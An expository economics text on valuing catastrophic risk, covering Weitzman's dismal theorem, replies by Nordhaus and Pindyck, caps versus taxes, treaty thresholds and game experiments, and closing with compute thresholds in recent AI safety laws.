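Some economists, including Howard and Sylvan, would consider starting with a limit when a catastrophe could damage the whole economy. A government would first decide how much total risk, or how much of the activity, to accept, and only then use costs per unit to find the cheapest way to stay within that limit. Supporters doubt that anyone can reliably calculate the damage per unit for such a catastrophe, and point out that preventing it may be too big a change to value at today's prices.

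### The dismal theorem

The best-known reason to doubt the damage figure comes from the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the "dismal theorem", which combines fat tails with a standard assumption about the value of money.

An extra dollar benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Economists call the benefit of one more dollar of consumption *marginal utility* and often assume it equals C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to 1 percent of its original level.

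The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let today's consumption be 1 and let Y be the logarithm of future consumption. Suppose Y follows a normal curve, which has thin tails.
2. Nobody knows how wide the curve is. Economists have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations.
3. Averaging over all the widths that the evidence allows turns the normal curve into a Student-t distribution. Its tail is fat, because the probability of a very low Y falls only as a power of its size.
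4. Marginal utility is C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηY), so it rises exponentially as Y falls.
5. To find the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, multiply marginal utility by probability and add up over all outcomes. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite.

Suppose η is 2 and the probability density falls with the tenth power of Y. Going from Y = −10 to Y = −20 divides the density by about 1,000 but multiplies marginal utility by about 485 million. More data would make the tail thinner, but any finite amount leaves a power law, which the exponential still outgrows in the end. (At Y = −10, people have less than a 20,000th of today's consumption, so the sum becomes infinite only because of outcomes that nobody could survive.)

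Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman didn't recommend this. He concluded that economists should acknowledge that cost-benefit estimates for such problems depend on assumptions about the tail that nobody can check.

Weitzman thought climate change was such a problem. Drawing on 22 published studies, he put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C at about 5 percent and the chance that it exceeds 10°C at about 1 percent. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming releases, for example from thawing permafrost. In the standard formula, sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks. Adding 0.067 to g for these gases raises a sensitivity of 3°C to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these results to a 5 percent chance of more than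 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C.

He called these numbers extremely crude, and they now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that climate sensitivity is between 2°C and 5°C, although that range doesn't include the effect of gases that warming itself releases.

### Where the tail stops

An analyst can remove the infinity, as Weitzman did, by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor. He based the floor on λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. If η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Studies of how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the floor at about 1 percent. A society may value its survival far more than a λ of 100 implies, but nobody knows how much more.

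In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Society would pay 83 percent of its consumption to remove the danger. When η is 2 and the catastrophe has probability p, this share is pλ/(1 + pλ), which gives the other rows below. The last column assumes that the world consumes $60 trillion a year and would have to prevent 40 billion tons of emissions a year to be safe.

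| Value of survival (λ) | Lowest possible consumption | Share of consumption society would pay | Average benefit per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | $500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | $1,250 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | $1,470 |

The danger and the number of tons are the same in every row, so the benefit per ton nearly triples only because λ changes. No experiment or survey of past disasters could show which λ is right.

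### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft of the reply he published in 2011, Nordhaus agrees that economists need to take extreme outcomes seriously. But he argues that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and he finds no good evidence that climate change meets them.

One condition of this argument is that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under this assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10²⁰. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be extremely expensive.

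The tail also has to be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion, η. In Nordhaus's simplified model, the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, and expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least k + 1. To see how fat real tails are, he collected data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. The fitted power was about 4.2 for all these disasters and about 2.4 for the very worst. Nordhaus concluded that the theorem would need more risk aversion than economists normally observe, since a power of 3 would require an η of at least 4.

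The margin seems smaller than that. His fitted powers describe the cumulative probability, which is proportional to c^(k+1), so the sum becomes infinite when η reaches the fitted power, not the fitted power plus one. For the worst disasters that power is about 2.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that economists commonly use for η. The 2.4 is a rough estimate, since the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Countries in crisis can also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, which might not be possible in a global catastrophe.

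Weitzman's version requires even less risk aversion. He puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, so any positive η gives an infinite sum. Economic history can't show which version is right for outcomes worse than any on record.

Nordhaus also objects to Weitzman's temperature estimates, which average the upper limits of separate studies. This exaggerates the uncertainty if the studies are at least partly independent. For example, if one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the average of their margins of error is about 16 times the margin for the combined data. Nordhaus also used ice-core records to argue that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12°C, which he thought was enough to rule out the infinite result.

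Weitzman had already considered a ceiling on temperature and thought it wouldn't help much, because damage functions are so unreliable for extreme warming. If the two simple formulas he compares are both set to give a 2 percent loss at 2.5°C, they give losses of 57 and 73 percent at 20°C. At 12°C they give 32 and 37 percent, so Nordhaus's ceiling would make the choice between them much less important, though it wouldn't rule out a formula that rises more steeply.

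Nordhaus's most useful point for a regulator is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. It concerns the value of a guaranteed extra dollar in a ruined world, and a limit on emissions may not provide that dollar. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect the choice between policies, however terrible they are.

He also gives the example of a city that plans for the worst earthquake it expects in 100 years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. The city then repeats the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the required distance soon stops changing, the city can safely ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the analysis has no stable answer, and the city has to choose a distance in some other way. A regulator could test an estimate of damage per unit in the same way, by changing where the tail is cut off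 and seeing whether the estimate settles.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared far more about the basic ideas behind the theorem than about its technical details. Reading the theorem for those ideas seems best, since a damage figure can be finite and still depend mostly on where the tail stops.

### Thin tails can also justify strong action

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that economists have paid too much attention to whether the tail is fat. He compares a fat-tailed distribution of future warming with a thin-tailed one, both chosen to give about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of warming above 10°C is about 4 percent with the fat tail and 0.7 percent with the thin one.

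In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and η is 2. Like Weitzman, he limits how valuable an extra dollar can become. The table applies his formulas to several values of this limit. Higher figures mean a greater expected benefit from reducing warming.

| Consumption at which an extra dollar stops gaining value | Expected marginal utility, fat tail | Expected marginal utility, thin tail |
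|---|---|---|
| 17% of normal | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 9% | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| 1% | 63 | 13.0 |
| 0.1% | 298 | 13.0 |

The thin tail gives the stronger case for action in the first row, and the two tails are about equal in the second. If the thin tail's average warming rises from 2°C to 3°C, the same as the fat tail's, its figure in the second row rises from 12.7 to about 22. To justify strict limits, a government therefore needs a large enough chance of a bad enough outcome that it can do something about, whether or not the tail is fat.

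However, the lower rows support Weitzman. The thin-tailed figure stays at 13 wherever the limit is set, but the fat-tailed figure more than quadruples when the limit moves from 1 percent to 0.1 percent of normal consumption. Pindyck has shown that choosing a limit removes the infinity, but he can't say which limit to choose.

### When a change is too big to value at today's prices

Weitzman's λ is the marginal amount society would pay, per unit of probability, to remove a very small risk. If λ is 1,000, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth 0.1 percent of consumption. Applying the same rate to a 0.5 percent risk gives 500 percent of consumption, which nobody could pay. The right answer is 83 percent, because each payment makes society poorer and the next dollar harder to give up.

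Multiplying the SCC by two trillion tons gave the wrong answer earlier because the damage per ton changed as the world became cooler. Here the value of a dollar also changes, and the error can go in either direction. Suppose a catastrophe would halve everyone's consumption and η is 2. The lost consumption is worth 0.5 at today's marginal utility, but the actual loss of utility is 1. The cost of prevention needs the same correction. Giving up 40 percent of consumption is a loss of 0.4 at today's marginal utility, but the actual loss is 0.67.

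Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, explain why analysts can usually ignore this problem. The combined effect of two projects on welfare includes a term that depends on the product of their sizes. If each project costs 0.1 percent of consumption, that product is 0.0001 percent. If each costs 30 percent, it is 9 percent, and the value of one project depends heavily on whether society also carries out the other. Dietz and Hepburn (2013) make a similar point about climate policy.

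### Two catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck show how this can mislead a government that faces several catastrophes. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will happen in the future unless society prevents them. Each halves consumption then, so together they reduce it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and in the future. Consumption, C, is otherwise 1 in both periods, and η is 2. Welfare is the sum of −1/C over the two periods, so a less negative number is better.

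| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing only one of the two catastrophes, and it doesn't matter which. An analyst who evaluated each one separately, assuming the other was still expected, would find that preventing it is worth 40 percent of consumption. That is more than the 35 percent it costs, so the analyst would wrongly recommend preventing both. An analyst who ignored the other catastrophe would find that prevention is worth only 33 percent and would recommend preventing neither.

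Preventing one catastrophe has a higher benefit when a second is coming, because people will be poorer and will need the saved consumption more. But after society has paid to prevent one, it would give up only 33 percent of what remains to prevent the other. The same incremental comparison applied to the sixth stool test, but here each unit is an entire catastrophe. If each prevention cost 30 percent, preventing both would be best.

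Starting with the worst catastrophe doesn't always work either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which the first is by far the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one. Preventing all three is better than preventing only the first, but the best choice is to prevent only the second and third.

Limiting risk before counting costs is a problem when there are several catastrophes to prevent. Pindyck imagines twelve, each worth 10 percent of GDP to prevent when considered alone, but nobody can spend 120 percent of GDP on prevention. If separate agencies set limits for pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, each limit could look reasonable while the total is unaffordable. Somebody has to compare the limits, and that requires knowing what each reduction in risk costs.

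Weitzman agrees that other risks could also be catastrophic, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology and runaway computer systems. But he thinks the evidence allows tighter bounds on some of them. For example, astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. He doesn't think these other dangers justify ignoring the tail risk of climate change.

### From a limit to a price

Once a government has a limit, it can work backwards to a price. Suppose firms carry on 100 units of some activity, and preventing q units costs q² million dollars, as in earlier examples. The government then takes four steps:

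1. It decides that it will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe.
2. It asks scientists how much activity is compatible with that risk. They say 60 units, so firms have to prevent 40.
3. It calculates the marginal control cost of the fortieth unit, which is $80 million.
4. It charges firms $80 million per unit, or issues 60 permits and lets firms trade them, in which case the price should settle near $80 million.

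The cuts cost $1.6 billion in total, an average of $40 million per unit. That average is the wrong price to charge, because at $40 million firms would prevent only the 20 units that cost less than that to prevent, and activity would stay at 80 units.

The $80 million is a control cost, so unlike an SCC, it changes with the cost of making cuts. If a new technology halves the cost of every cut, the price that meets the limit falls to $40 million and activity stays at 60 units. If the government had instead set a charge of $80 million because that was the damage per unit, the new technology wouldn't change the charge, and firms would cut activity to 20 units. If cuts are twice as expensive as expected, a fixed charge of $80 million leaves activity at 80 units, 20 over the limit. Permits would keep activity at 60, but their price would double.

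The British government has valued emissions this way in its policy appraisals since 2009. Kaufman and colleagues proposed a similar method for the United States, working back from a date for reaching net-zero emissions, and Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz also favour prices consistent with a climate target. An official deciding whether to insulate a school can use such a price in place of the social cost of carbon (SCC) to judge whether insulation is a cheap way to meet the target, but the price doesn't measure the harm done by a ton of emissions.

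### Is the limit arbitrary?

Pindyck objects that nobody has given an economic justification for the 2°C climate target or shown that exceeding it would be catastrophic. He argues that negotiators turned to temperature targets because economists couldn't agree on the social cost of carbon, which Nordhaus estimated at $11 per ton and Stern at well over $200. The negotiators settled on 2°C, then converted it into a concentration of carbon dioxide and finally into cuts in emissions.

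In a 2013 article for the Cato Institute, he recommended instead that governments introduce a tax of about $20 per ton straight away, then raise or lower it as they learn more. He thought the possibility of a catastrophe might justify as much as $200, but nobody had yet made that case with plausible probabilities.

Defenders of targets can reply that nobody has shown any carbon price to be optimal either. They can argue that a limit derived from an SCC between $11 and $200 is no better founded than one a government chooses directly, and that the public can less easily see the choice behind the SCC-based limit. They can also compare a target to fire insurance, which people buy without knowing the exact chance of a fire. Weitzman's *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* uses numerical examples to estimate what various limits on greenhouse gas concentrations would be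 worth as protection against extreme warming. In his 2009 paper, he suggested comparing the cost of climate insurance with the roughly 3 percent of national income that the United States already spent on a clean environment.

Pindyck's own 2010 paper partly supports this reply. He writes that the world should act on a near-existential threat without waiting for a complicated analysis, provided the threat is not too improbable and the world can reduce it. But he adds that insurance can cost more than it is worth. The comparison with insurance is a good reason to have some limit, but it doesn't show that 2°C is better than 1.5°C or 2.5°C.

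Weitzman notes that the climate can take centuries to respond fully to greenhouse gases, so a government that starts with a low tax while it waits to learn more may discover its mistake too late to correct it. But investments in clean energy are also hard to reverse, so a government that starts with a very strict limit may waste a lot of money. It isn't obvious which problem is worse without some estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

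A government can use OMB's break-even test to make its limit less arbitrary. Suppose that, near 60 units, each further unit prevented lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 100,000. Paying $80 million to prevent the last unit then makes sense only if the catastrophe would cost at least $8 trillion. Tightening the limit to 50 units would cost another $900 million and lower the chance by 1 in 10,000, so it makes sense only if the catastrophe would cost at least $9 trillion. The limit is therefore too loose if the government expects the catastrophe to cost $50 trillion, and too strict if it expects $5 trillion.

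## How the shape of the risk changes the best cap

To test whether a limit breaks even, a regulator has to estimate how much risk the last few units add. That depends on the shape of the risk curve, so two activities that are equally dangerous today can need very different caps. The example below uses hypothetical numbers.

Firms carry out 10 units of the activity, their full capacity. When activity is at q units, one more unit is worth (12 − q) billion dollars to society, so the first unit is worth almost $12 billion and the last about $2 billion. A catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, and at 10 units its probability is 10 percent. The expected loss is therefore $100 billion, or an average of $10 billion per unit.

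The probability at lower levels of activity follows one of four curves:

- Case A: each unit adds one percentage point.
- Case B: the probability is 0.1 percent times q², so it is 0.4 percent at 2 units and 10 percent at 10.
- Case C: there is no risk up to 8 units and a 10 percent risk above that. Everyone knows where this step is.
- Case D: there is a step like the one in case C, but nobody knows where. It is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 10 units.

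A cap of k units costs society the value of the units it rules out, which is 70 − 12k + k²/2 billion dollars. A cap of 8, for example, rules out two units worth about $3 billion each and costs $6 billion.

In case A, every unit does $10 billion of expected damage, and units after the second are worth less than that, so the best cap is 2. In case B, the expected damage is q² billion dollars, so the marginal damage is 2q. This equals the marginal value of a unit, 12 − q, at 4 units, so the best cap is 4. In case C, a cap of 8 removes the whole risk, so a stricter cap only adds to the cost. In case D, each unit between 6 and 10 adds 2.5 percentage points of risk, or $25 billion of expected damage, and is worth at most $6 billion. Units below 6 add no risk, so the best cap is 6.

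| Case | Best cap | Risk that remains | Benefit | Control cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units | 2% | $80bn | $48bn | $32bn |
| B | 4 units | 1.6% | $84bn | $30bn | $54bn |
| C | 8 units | 0 | $100bn | $6bn | $94bn |
| D | 6 units | 0 | $100bn | $16bn | $84bn |

### Using a figure from today's level of activity

Suppose the regulator has a single damage figure, estimated at today's level of 10 units, and sets the cap where one more unit is worth that much. The table shows the resulting cap for each type of figure, with its net benefit in brackets.

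| Case | Best cap | Cap from average damage | Cap from marginal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 ($32bn) | 2 ($32bn) | 2 ($32bn) |
| B | 4 ($54bn) | 2 ($48bn) | 0 ($30bn) |
| C | 8 ($94bn) | 2 ($52bn) | None ($0) |
| D | 6 ($84bn) | 2 ($52bn) | 0 ($30bn) |

The two figures agree only in case A, where risk is proportional to activity. In the other three cases, using the average gives a better result than using the marginal figure, although neither leads to the best cap. But using the average can give a worse result when it includes background risk that no cap removes. If 9 of the 10 percentage points were background risk and the rest were proportional to activity, a cap of 2 would cost $48 billion and prevent only $8 billion of damage. The marginal figure of $1 billion would rightly lead to no cap.

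The marginal figure fails in case B because the regulator calculates it at 10 units instead of at the proposed cap. Marginal damage at 10 units is $20 billion, more than even the first unit is worth, so the regulator bans the activity. At 4 units, marginal damage is $8 billion, which equals the value of the next unit.

Recalculating marginal damage after each change doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the regulator bans the activity, marginal damage falls to zero. Removing the cap then brings activity back to 10 units and marginal damage back to $20 billion, and this cycle could repeat forever. Moving only halfway to the newly calculated cap each time works better here. Activity goes from 10 units to 5, then 3.5, 4.25 and 3.9, and settles at 4. A regulator who knows the whole curve can solve for 4 directly.

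### A step in a known place

Marginal damage is zero on both sides of a known step, as in the earlier example where all the danger began at 80 units. In case C, a regulator who tightened the cap a little at a time would pay $2.5 billion to go from 10 units to 9, see no benefit and stop before reaching 8. The regulator has to compare the total net benefits of a few widely spaced options, for example $94 billion with a cap of 8 units, $52 billion with a cap of 2 and zero with no cap.

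As with Pindyck's programmes, comparing averages doesn't show where to stop. A cap of 2 prevents 8 units, with an average benefit of $12.5 billion per unit and an average cost of $6 billion, so it passes the test. But preventing the first two units brings the entire $100 billion benefit for $6 billion, so the $42 billion spent on preventing the other six brings no further benefit. Even a complete ban passes, with an average benefit of $10 billion per unit and an average cost of $7 billion.

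### A step in an unknown place

Marginal analysis works better in case D than in case C, even though the regulator knows less. The step could be anywhere from 6 to 10 units, so every unit in that range has some chance of crossing it. Expected damage therefore rises smoothly, by $25 billion per unit. The regulator can start at 10 units and keep tightening the cap as long as each unit removed would have added more expected damage than it is worth.

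The regulator should set the cap below the best guess of where the step is. A cap of 8, the middle of the range, leaves a 50 percent chance that activity is already past the step. Lowering the cap from 8 to 6 costs $10 billion and removes $50 billion of expected damage, which raises the net benefit from $44 billion to $84 billion.

If scientists could find the exact position of the step before the regulator set the cap, the average control cost would fall from $16 billion to about $6.7 billion, so the research would be worth up to $9.3 billion.

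The best cap can be above the safe end of the range. If the catastrophe cost $160 billion instead of $1,000 billion, each unit between 6 and 10 would add $4 billion of expected damage. The best cap would then be 8, and society would accept the remaining 5 percent risk of catastrophe.

The result of marginal analysis also depends on the current level of activity. If the step lay somewhere between 5 and 7 units, cutting from 10 units to 7 would cost $10.5 billion and bring no benefit. Cutting further to 5 units would cost another $12 billion and bring the full $100 billion benefit. A regulator looking only at the units just below 10 would see no reason to start, as in case C.

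If the step were equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 10 units, each unit would add one percentage point of risk, as in case A. Under that assumption, someone who thinks there is a step but doesn't know where can use average damage per unit.

### Caps and taxes when control costs are uncertain

When the regulator knows what each unit is worth, as in the cases so far, a cap and a tax can have the same effect. In case B, a tax of $8 billion per unit would also bring activity down to 4 units. The choice between them matters when control costs are uncertain, as Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

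Suppose one more unit is worth either 14 − q or 10 − q billion dollars, with equal probability, and the regulator must choose a cap or a tax before learning which. As in the previous section, only the cap fixes the level of activity. The table gives the best cap and the best tax in each case, with the average net benefit of each.

| Case | Best cap | Net benefit with the cap | Best tax per unit | Net benefit with the tax |
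|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units | $32bn | $10bn | $34bn |
| B | 4 units | $54bn | $8bn | $52bn |
| C | 8 units | $94bn | $6bn | $86bn |
| D | 6 units | $84bn | $8bn | $72bn |

The tax works better in case A because each unit does $10 billion of damage regardless of how many others there are, so firms should carry on only the units worth more than $10 billion. In case C, a tax of $4 billion would be right on average, but if the activity turned out to be more valuable, firms would stay at 10 units and the whole risk would remain. To be safe, the regulator has to charge $6 billion, but if the activity then turns out to be less valuable, firms cut back to 4 units for no benefit.

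Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

where σ² is the variance of marginal control cost, C″ is how fast that cost rises as firms prevent more units, and B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, which is negative when the benefit falls. A tax is better if marginal control cost is the steeper of the two, and a cap is better if marginal benefit is. In the example σ² is 4 and C″ is 1. In case B, B″ is −2. The tax saves $2 billion by letting firms prevent fewer units when prevention is expensive, but it loses $4 billion because activity strays from the level where risk is acceptable. The cap therefore wins by $2 billion, as in the table. The formula assumes that both marginal curves are roughly straight lines, so it can't be used directly for a step, but a step is an extreme case of steep damage.

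Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula because it hurts both policies equally, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. If prevention tends to be expensive when it is most needed, the cap gains an advantage, because a tax would let firms do less prevention at those times.

Weitzman's examples of steep benefits include a river about to become too polluted for swimming. He suggests that in an emergency airlift, the government should order the number of flights it needs, even if it doesn't get them from the cheapest airlines, because offering a price per flight could bring too few planes. He also warns against taxes when marginal control cost is nearly flat. If every unit in the example were worth exactly $5 billion, a tax of $4.9 billion would leave all 10 units in place, and a tax of $5.1 billion would eliminate them.

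The case for a tax is stronger when there are many independent firms, because a tax leaves the cuts to whichever firms can make them cheaply. But a government can get the same advantage with a fixed number of tradable permits, an idea Weitzman credits to the economist John Dales.

Carbon dioxide is hard to classify because the shape of its damage depends on the time span. A single year's emissions barely change the total amount in the air, so marginal damage is nearly flat over a year, which favours a tax. Over several decades, emissions could push the climate past a tipping point, which favours limiting the total.

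A more flexible tax could do better than either policy. In case B the government could charge firms as a group the expected damage of q² billion dollars, and they would choose the best level of activity whatever that activity turned out to be worth. In case C it could charge $100 billion for going over 8 units, which would work much like a cap. Kang (2026), in a paper that borrows Weitzman's title, *Prices vs. Quantities*, notes that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this criticism in 2002. Weitzman had considered such taxes but thought them too complicated to use in practice. Another problem is that, with many firms, the damage from one firm's units depends on what the others do.

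Kang considers a different uncertainty, in which the regulator knows the average harm per unit across users but not which users are more harmful, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Suppose one user consumes 2 units and another 8, and the average of their harm rates is $10 per unit. If both do $10 of harm per unit, the total is $100. If the heavy user does $20 per unit and the light user none, the total is $160. The worst case depends on the heavy user's consumption, so the regulator should put a ceiling on each user's consumption and leave anyone below it alone. A uniform tax equal to the average harm is best only if the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit.

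This result is a reason for a regulator who knows only an average to prefer ceilings. But Kang's ceiling applies to each user separately, and he assumes that a given user's units are all equally harmful. His model therefore doesn't cover a danger that depends on everyone's combined activity, as in the four cases above.

### When countries share a threshold

A single regulator can impose the best cap, but countries that share a dangerous threshold have to agree on a cap and then comply with it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) analyses when they will do so. Its numerical example has 20 identical countries. Each unit of emissions that one country prevents gives every country a benefit of 1 by slowing gradual climate change, and preventing q units costs that country q²/2.

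If there were no threshold, the best joint plan would be for each country to prevent 20 units, or 400 in total. The next unit would cost 20 and bring 1 to each of 20 countries, so marginal analysis would give no reason to prevent more. If the countries know they will suffer a catastrophe unless they prevent 600 units in total, each could prevent 30 instead. This would cost each country an extra 250 and bring it 200 in ordinary benefits, so they should do it if the catastrophe would cost each of them more than 50. As in case C, only a comparison of total costs and benefits shows this.

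Each country might still be tempted to rely on the others' prevention. A country that prevents 1 unit instead of 30 saves 449.5 in costs and loses 29 in ordinary benefits, for a net gain of 420.5, but it also triggers the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost it more than that gain, it will keep to the plan without outside enforcement. A treaty then only has to coordinate the countries, since each already wants to do its part if the others do theirs.

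Uncertainty about the threshold changes the joint plan very little. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 550 to 650, the countries should still eliminate the risk if the catastrophe would cost each of them more than 78. Barrett also finds that, without strong risk aversion, the best joint plan is nearly the same whether the distribution of the threshold has thin or fat tails.

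But the temptation to cheat becomes much stronger, because a country that prevents one unit less saves 31.5 and raises the probability of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. It will keep to the plan only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 3,150. Barrett's table gives 9,923, which seems to be a mistake, because his formula for how much each country would choose to prevent gives 3,150. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect in his model if countries care only about the expected loss.

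### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction on 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and everyone lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, players announced nonbinding pledges.

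Holding back an expensive chip saves a player €0.95. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, but one missing chip matters less when the threshold's range is wider. The third column shows a player's expected loss from holding back one chip when the group would otherwise have been safe.

| Threshold | Extra risk from one missing chip | Expected loss to the player | Groups that eliminated the risk | Players who kept their pledge |
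|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 points | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 points | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 5 points | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 3.3 points | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 1 point | €0.15 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the expected loss drops below €0.95, as the theory predicts. With a threshold between 140 and 160, the chip was still well worth contributing for the group, since it cost €1 and brought the ten players €8 in total. Pure self-interest predicts no contributions, but players did contribute some chips, probably because the cheap ones cost so little. Students playing once for a few euros may not behave like governments, but without the incentive it is hard to explain why cooperation changed so sharply over such a small difference in the range.

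Scientists might be able to narrow the range by detecting early signs that a tipping point is near. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of such a warning on 240 people playing in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range was narrower.

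| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $84–$156 from round six | $109 | 40% |
| $108–$132 from round six | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The increase from 30 to 70 percent of groups wasn't statistically significant, though, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning reached $132, the amount needed to be completely safe.

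The groups that never got a warning had a low success rate, but most of the gap between them and the groups that knew the threshold may reflect a sensible response to uncertainty rather than a failure to cooperate. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, a group maximises its total expected earnings by contributing about $107 and accepting a 56 percent chance of catastrophe. These groups contributed $101 on average.

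## Compute thresholds that decide which AI models are regulated

AI laws mostly apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so the regulator has to decide which models are worth covering. The control cost is what developers spend on testing, reporting and publishing safety plans, and the benefit is the expected harm this work prevents.

### The thresholds in current laws

President Biden set an early threshold in Executive Order 14110 in 2023. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests (Heim 2024, *(Training) Compute Thresholds*). The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

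The European Union's AI Act has a lower general threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities don't justify the classification, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

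Three American states set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. One of them, California, enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Any developer that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

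New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered some smaller models made by *distillation*, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. JD Supra puts the cutoff for those at $5 million of compute. In March 2026 the state replaced this definition of a covered model with California's, which doesn't mention distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment also added the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

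Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill has the same compute and revenue tests, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, but also makes large developers pay for an annual independent audit. California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

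| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | None | 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can add models; developers can contest | Enacted 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million of revenue | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million of revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
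| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million of revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states.

Outsiders can only estimate how many models each threshold covers, because developers publish their training compute less often than they used to. In April 2024, Heim knew of no public model above 10²⁶, but training runs grow quickly and that figure is now old. The number of firms is easier to estimate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies are building the most advanced systems.

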